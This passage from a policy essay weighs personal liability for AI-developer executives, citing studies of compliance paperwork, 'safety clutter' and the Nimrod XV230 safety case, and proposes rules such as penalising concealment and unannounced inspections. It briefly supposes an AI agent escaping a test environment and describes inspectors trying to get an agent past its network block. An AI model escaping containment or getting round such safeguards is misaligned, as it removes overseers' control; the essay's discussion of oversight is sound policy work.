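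Krawiec found only three large studies of whether the compliance programmes recommended in federal sentencing guidelines reduce lawbreaking, and none found that they did. In the most recent, Marie McKendall and two colleagues found that companies with more of the recommended features had more wilful and repeated workplace safety violations, the kind that managers are most likely to know about. The researchers suspected that some companies used the programmes to hide managers' involvement or to reduce their liability. But a company that inspectors keep catching also has good reason to set up a programme, which could produce the same correlation. All three studies are more than twenty years old, and they concern companies' conduct, not executives' personal liability.

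Judges then accept the paperwork as evidence that the organization complied with the law. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions on job discrimination from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of policies and procedures that an employer had not discriminated.

In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), an employee said her supervisor had harassed her. Company policy told her to complain to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The judge acknowledged these flaws but ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

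*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) uses the same sample to compare policies that judges examined with policies they accepted without examination. Each policy that a judge examined and found adequate was associated with a fall of about 70 per cent in the odds that the employee won anything. For each policy accepted unexamined, the fall was about 67 per cent. Employers therefore benefited almost as much from an unexamined policy as from one found adequate, and judges accepted nearly twice as many policies unexamined as they examined and approved.

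Krieger and colleagues can't tell whether the policies persuaded the judges or whether judges who had already sided with the employer cited the policies afterwards. They doubt the second explanation accounts for everything, partly because the association was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees.

These findings apply only partly to an AI executive's trial. Edelman and colleagues found that judges deferred most when they had to rule on something they couldn't observe and when the person suing had little power. A frontier model's safety is about as hard to observe as an employer's motive. But a prosecutor has far more resources than most dismissed employees, and if the executive has to prove that she took care, the prosecutor has a strong reason to challenge her paperwork.

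### Safety clutter

Much of this paperwork never reaches a court. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish the activities that companies carry out to manage safety from the prevention of injury. They argue that these activities are primarily a performance, although they may also prevent injuries. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) found in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* that the safety professionals they studied concentrated on administration and on demonstrating safety, and that many couldn't say what a given task was for.

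In 2018 Drew Rae and his colleagues called procedures, documents and roles "safety clutter" if they exist in the name of safety but do not make the work itself safer. They described three ways it builds up, and each could happen at an AI developer. Testers might have to write up the same result separately for the board, the safety framework and a state regulator. Managers might apply the rules for an agent that can run commands to a tool that only corrects spelling. A ten-minute test might require a forty-question form.

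People usually add a procedure after an accident, but hardly anything prompts them to remove one. Liability makes this worse, because an executive who removes a useless form has to worry that a prosecutor will ask about it after the next accident.

For *Safety clutter*, Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues interviewed construction safety specialists in groups and visited 11 building sites. Three of their four types of clutter are activities that could be useful if companies designed or carried them out better, so an executive who cuts whole procedures may also remove some protection. Their review of earlier research lists defensive documentation, blame-shifting, customers' audits and overlapping regulations among the causes. They think clutter distracts from serious dangers, but accept that a direct link to serious injuries needs more evidence.

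### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that had no automatic fire suppression.

The aircraft had a safety case, a documented argument that its dangers were under control. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work on it between 2001 and 2005. A Ministry of Defence team managed the contract and completed the safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the investigation that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

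BAE had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot pipe, was in both groups. According to the review's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE deliberately did not tell its customer how much it had left unfinished. The ministry's team, which had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project, did not read BAE's reports carefully and later classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of the reports.

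Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off happened during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Very few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew that the safety case existed. He called this culture "paper safety" and complained that consultants padded safety cases to give them a "thud factor" and to justify their invoices.

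He concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. He blamed the flawed one on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, not on fear of prosecution, and wrote that budget cuts and constant reorganisation had distracted the ministry from safety. Paper compliance can therefore flourish without personal liability, so exempting executives wouldn't eliminate it. If QinetiQ's managers had needed to prove due diligence, they could hardly have defended signing off reports they hadn't read.

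### What the records are good for

The Nimrod file was useful only after the crew had died. Because BAE's staff had written "Open" beside H73, investigators could establish what each organisation had failed to do about it. An inspector who read the file in 2005 could have asked what each organisation was doing about H73 while the aircraft was still flying.

Records let outsiders check a company's work after the people involved have forgotten the details. Anthropic found its fourth cyber-testing incident months after it happened because the transcripts still existed. Records also make lying riskier. An officer who says in a meeting that testing went well can later claim that someone misunderstood her, but if she signs a statement that staff ran 300 trials, an investigator can count them.

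Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases "invaluable" if used properly. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", because people who set out to show that an aircraft is safe tend to conclude that it is. He also wanted them to be short and written in-house, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. For an AI developer, those people would include the engineers who monitor its agents.

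### Silence, blame and refused jobs

Some executives will respond to liability by writing less down. At a meeting about hiring and promotion at Lucky Stores, an American supermarket chain, a consultant asked for an example of a stereotype. Managers gave some, and in 1992 a court admitted their comments as evidence in a sex discrimination case. Krawiec reports that legal advisers later advised managers to avoid discussing stereotypes in diversity training, and companies to write the training materials with a future lawsuit in mind. Training that followed this advice would lack the frank discussion that might have made it useful. Lawyers could similarly make an AI developer's safety meetings less useful by taking the worst scenarios off the agenda.

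Liability doesn't always silence people, though. It seems to have made some Delaware chief financial officers disclose bad news sooner. Financial losses have to come out eventually, so disclosing them early may reduce the blame. But a researcher's doubt about a test may never come out unless somebody writes it down, so staying silent is more tempting.

Evidence of executives deliberately avoiding knowledge is harder to find, partly because those who do it well leave no trace. A due diligence defence at least discourages the practice, since an executive with no records of diligence will probably lose.

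Executives can also push the blame downwards, as John Park tried to do at his trial over Acme's warehouses. A developer could do this in advance by naming a middle manager as the person responsible for a release. But blame doesn't have to stay with the most junior person involved. The Nimrod investigation, for example, placed primary responsibility within the ministry's team on the team's leader, head of air vehicle and safety manager.

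Good candidates may refuse a job that could ruin them. In a 2024 survey of security leaders in Britain and America, commissioned by the security software company BlackFog, 70 per cent said that stories of security chiefs being held personally liable had worsened their opinion of the role. About a third thought such prosecutions left security chiefs in a no-win position, because employers might punish them for reporting failures and prosecutors might charge them for staying quiet. However, worried security chiefs are potential customers for BlackFog, and the survey came soon after the Sullivan and Brown cases had frightened the profession. People with a low opinion of a job may also still take it.

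Some refusals would be useful. If a candidate won't become head of safety unless she can delay a release, the developer has to either give her that power or explain to its board why nobody competent will take the job.

### Who pays the penalty

Much of this defensive behaviour comes from fear of penalties that executives seldom pay themselves. *Outside Director Liability* (2006), by Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, reported 13 cases in the 25 years from 1980 in which outside directors of American public companies (directors who don't work for the company) paid damages, settlements or legal costs with their own money. Enron and WorldCom were among them. They thought lost time, aggravation and damage to reputation were greater threats to these directors than financial loss. The count is twenty years old and leaves out officers, who would make most decisions about releasing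 a model.

Insurance and indemnification weaken a penalty in proportion to the share of it they cover. Suppose that, with regular audits, a $2.2 million fine is just enough to deter an executive from skipping a test. If her company or its insurer pays 90 per cent of any fine, the fine has to be $22 million to have the same effect on her.

Delaware lets a company reimburse an officer for a criminal fine if she acted in good faith, reasonably believed that she was not acting against the company's interests, and had no reasonable cause to think her conduct was unlawful. An officer who was honest but careless may well meet that test. A developer could therefore reimburse its officers for fines meant to punish carelessness, unless an AI law prohibits this.

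New Zealand's workplace safety law bans insurance against fines imposed under it. Any part of a policy that covers such a fine has no effect, and anyone who offers insurance or an indemnity for one commits an offence. The ban doesn't apply to legal costs or the money a court orders a defendant to pay to victims, so executives can still insure against both.

### Rules that would limit the paperwork

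A legislature can keep personal liability and reduce its side effects, but each remedy has a cost.

The law should **punish concealment more heavily than recorded error**. Suppose an executive discovers that staff skipped a test. If she records the lapse, she will pay $100,000. If she hides it, there is a one in five chance that investigators will find out. Hiding it will cost her less on average unless the penalty for concealment is more than $500,000. The main drawback is that prosecutors have to prove she hid it deliberately, which takes time and will sometimes fail. Executives may also send regulators large numbers of trivial disclosures to avoid suspicion. Regulators could discourage that by requiring a one-page summary of the worst problems and treating a serious omission from it as evidence of concealment.

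**Protecting reported near misses** would further reduce the risk executives take by being honest. American pilots who report an unintentional violation to a programme run by NASA within ten days generally avoid a fine or a suspended licence, although the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An AI law could similarly protect executives who report that an agent got out of a test environment but staff stopped it before it did any harm. The drawback is that some careless executives will escape punishment, and a few will report only because they expect an inspection soon. The protection should therefore end once an investigation has begun, and it shouldn't cover an executive who reports the same failure twice without fixing it.

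**Limits on indemnification** would make executives bear the penalty themselves. An AI law could copy New Zealand's ban on covering fines while still letting the developer pay for an executive's lawyer. Without that exception, an innocent executive might plead guilty because she couldn't afford a long trial. Executives would probably demand higher salaries in response to the ban, and a developer could undo much of its effect by paying them enough to cover an expected fine. The ban would also discourage candidates with modest savings more than rich founders, for whom a fine may hardly matter.

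**Holding back pay** avoids part of this problem, because a company can cancel a bonus more easily than a court can collect a fine. In the example with audits, the executive would earn a $1 million bonus for launching on time. If her company held the bonus for four years and cancelled it whenever an audit found a skipped test, the further punishment needed to deter her would fall from $2.2 million to $1.2 million. Executives would ask for more pay in return for waiting. The arrangement could also give an executive whose bonus is due soon a strong reason to hide a problem until she is paid. The company should cancel the bonus if she skips a test or hides a result, but not if she reports bad news.

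**Inspecting safeguards while they work** is the most direct remedy, because it gives courts better evidence than documents. Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases examined how people had produced the documents but seldom whether the contents were right. He cited a similar complaint to the Ladbroke Grove rail crash inquiry from a former railway inspector, who said auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what was actually happening. At an AI developer, an inspector would try to get an agent past its network block, or trigger an alarm at 3 am and time the response.

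Such inspections need skilled people, but not very many. If each took as much work as METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic's research, and five developers each had four inspections a year, the regulator would need about a dozen full-time inspectors. Hiring them would be harder, because developers want the same people and can pay them more. Inspectors would also see trade secrets and interrupt urgent work. Even if a safeguard stops every attack the inspectors try, it may still fail against a different one.

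Developers would prepare for inspections just as they prepare documents for court. An inspector should therefore arrive unannounced and choose that day which safeguard to attack, so that the easiest way to pass is to keep all of them working.
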